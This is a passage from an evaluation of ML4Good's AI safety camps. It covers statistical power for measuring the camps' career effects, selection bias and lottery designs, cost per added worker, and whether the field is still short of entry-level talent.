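Here n is the number of people in each group, and p is the share who would enter the field without a camp. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the camp has no effect. The number 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. Nobody has measured p for ML4Good's applicants, so the calculation below assumes 25%. With 20 people in each group:

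d = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 2.8 × 0.137 = 0.38

With 20 participants and 20 rejected applicants from one camp, the smallest detectable difference in the share entering the field is about 38 percentage points. If five of the rejected applicants entered the field, about 13 of the participants would have to do so. Pooling 12 camps gives 240 people in each group and reduces the detectable difference to 11 points, or about 87 participants against 60 rejected applicants.

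| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One camp | 20 | 38 points |
| Twelve camps | 240 | 11 points |
| Twelve camps, only the five applicants on each side of the cutoff | 60 | 22 points |

The formula assumes that the organisers can trace everyone, that people's careers are independent of one another, and that results vary as much among participants as among rejected applicants. Calculating the variation among participants more exactly changes the first two differences to about 40 and 12 points. Friends from a camp may also help each other find jobs, which would make the true uncertainty even larger.

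EffiSciences' estimate of 3.7 added full-time workers per camp equals 18.5 percentage points in a camp of 20, if each worker is one person. A study of one camp could not confirm an effect of that size, but a study of five probably could. If a camp adds only one worker, the effect is five percentage points, and detecting it would take nearly 1,200 people in each study group. Reaching that number would take about 59 camps, far more than ML4Good has held. A study with no significant result could therefore be consistent with a useless camp or a fairly good one, so ML4Good should publish the range of effects consistent with its data.

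Even the rejected interviewees differ from the participants, because staff use the interview to judge motivation and plans, which are also likely to predict who enters the field. If the interviews work, participants would have entered the field more often than rejected interviewees even without the camp, and the comparison would exaggerate the camp's effect. A regression discontinuity design reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, whose scores may differ only by luck. Fewer people qualify for this comparison, so the smallest detectable difference doubles, as the last row of the table shows.

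A small lottery would be a cleaner solution. If ML4Good rated ten applicants about equally for the last five places at each camp, it could draw lots among them. After 12 camps, it would have admitted 60 people by lot and rejected 60, with no systematic difference between the two groups except the camp. It could still admit every applicant it clearly preferred. Rejected applicants might dislike losing by chance, but the selection process already involves a good deal of luck.

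Someone who works with ML4Good expects a camp's three best participants to matter most, and objected that a comparison near the admissions cutoff measures the effect on the weakest. This person also disputed that the cutoff is arbitrary, because a programme may admit everyone above a fixed standard and leave places empty, but agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates usually differ little. Thomas-Walters, answering a similar point from another commenter, argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so talent programmes in general may change the careers of marginal participants more.

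Neither argument came with data. A brilliant student who would have entered the field anyway gains little from a camp, while one who had never considered it could account for most of the camp's value. The near-miss study would help ML4Good decide whether to make a camp slightly larger, but it would be weaker evidence on whether to hold the camp at all.

### Cost per added worker

EffiSciences' 2023 figures imply a very low cost for each full-time worker it believed the camps had added. The cost is higher with the average camp budget from 2025, and higher still if a camp adds fewer people.

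| Case | Cost | Added full-time workers | Cost per added worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, 2023 figures | 36 × €900 = €32,400 | 7.4 | About €4,400 |
| One average camp, same effect per camp | €30,000 | 3.7 | About €8,100 |
| One average camp, smaller effect | €30,000 | 1 | €30,000 |

The figure of one worker in the last row is an assumption, included because the 3.7 was the organisers' own forecast and used a broad definition of work. The cost per added worker depends much more on the uncertain number of added workers than on the price of houses or teachers. Displacement would raise this cost further. If half of the added workers took jobs that equally good people would have filled, and those people then left the field, every cost in the last column would double.

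The €900 figure probably excludes volunteers' time, and the €30,000 figure probably excludes most travel and perhaps central salaries. Participants with jobs also use up holiday or lose pay. If 20 people each gave up seven working days, valued at an illustrative €200 a day, their time would add €28,000. A funder might ignore that expense, but it is part of the camp's total cost to everyone involved.

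Later training is another omission. An alumnus may need ARENA and a MATS fellowship before getting a job, and each programme could then take credit for the same career while counting only its own low cost. Such overlaps are common among later-stage programmes. Of 647 people who had joined one of nine later-stage fellowships, 139 had done at least one other. Adding up the programmes' claims would count these people more than once, and the full cost of training them includes every programme they attended.

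Even €30,000 could be good value for bringing one person into the field if they would otherwise have worked on something else for decades, but it would be poor value if they left after six months or if employers already had more suitable applicants than they could hire.

### Is entry-level talent still short?

When EffiSciences started the camps in 2022, it wanted to reach talented students who had barely heard of AI safety. The supply of beginners has since grown a lot. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. ML4Good's 11 announced or expected camps for the year would add about 220 people at an earlier stage. Many of them would then apply for the same fellowships, several of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so an alumnus who wins a place may well displace a similar applicant.

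MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Employers without enough supervisors become extremely selective because they need people who can work alone from the start. MATS also found that AI tools were raising the standard human researchers have to meet. Its conclusion about senior researchers carries some weight because MATS trains many people early in their careers and might have been expected to report a shortage of them.

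Low acceptance rates do not prove that the field has enough good applicants. Some fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests their organisers could not find enough candidates they considered suitable. A good beginners' course could improve the candidates as well as increase their number. Today's beginners are also the only source of future senior researchers, though this argument is weaker for anyone who shares ML4Good's view that very capable AI may arrive soon.

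Outside research, organisations have trouble finding experienced managers, operations staff, grantmakers and people who understand both technology and government. One count found only about seven fellowships for non-research roles, with around 300 fellows a year. A single appointment in these roles can matter a great deal, because an institute that hires a good head of operations may then be able to take on several researchers.

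Employers with such vacancies often have to choose between experienced managers who know little about AI safety and committed beginners who have never managed anything. ML4Good can help the managers by introducing them to the field's arguments, people and organisations. This makes the move towards mid-career participants and the governance track more promising than training more junior researchers. That introduction may not be enough for field-building jobs, which often require contacts built over years and detailed knowledge of who is doing what.

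ML4Good could test this by asking the employers of its alumni. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an appointment, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. The placement added little if they would have hired the runner-up without regret, but it probably added a worker if they would have advertised again or left the post empty. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would show which jobs are hardest to fill and whom ML4Good should recruit next.
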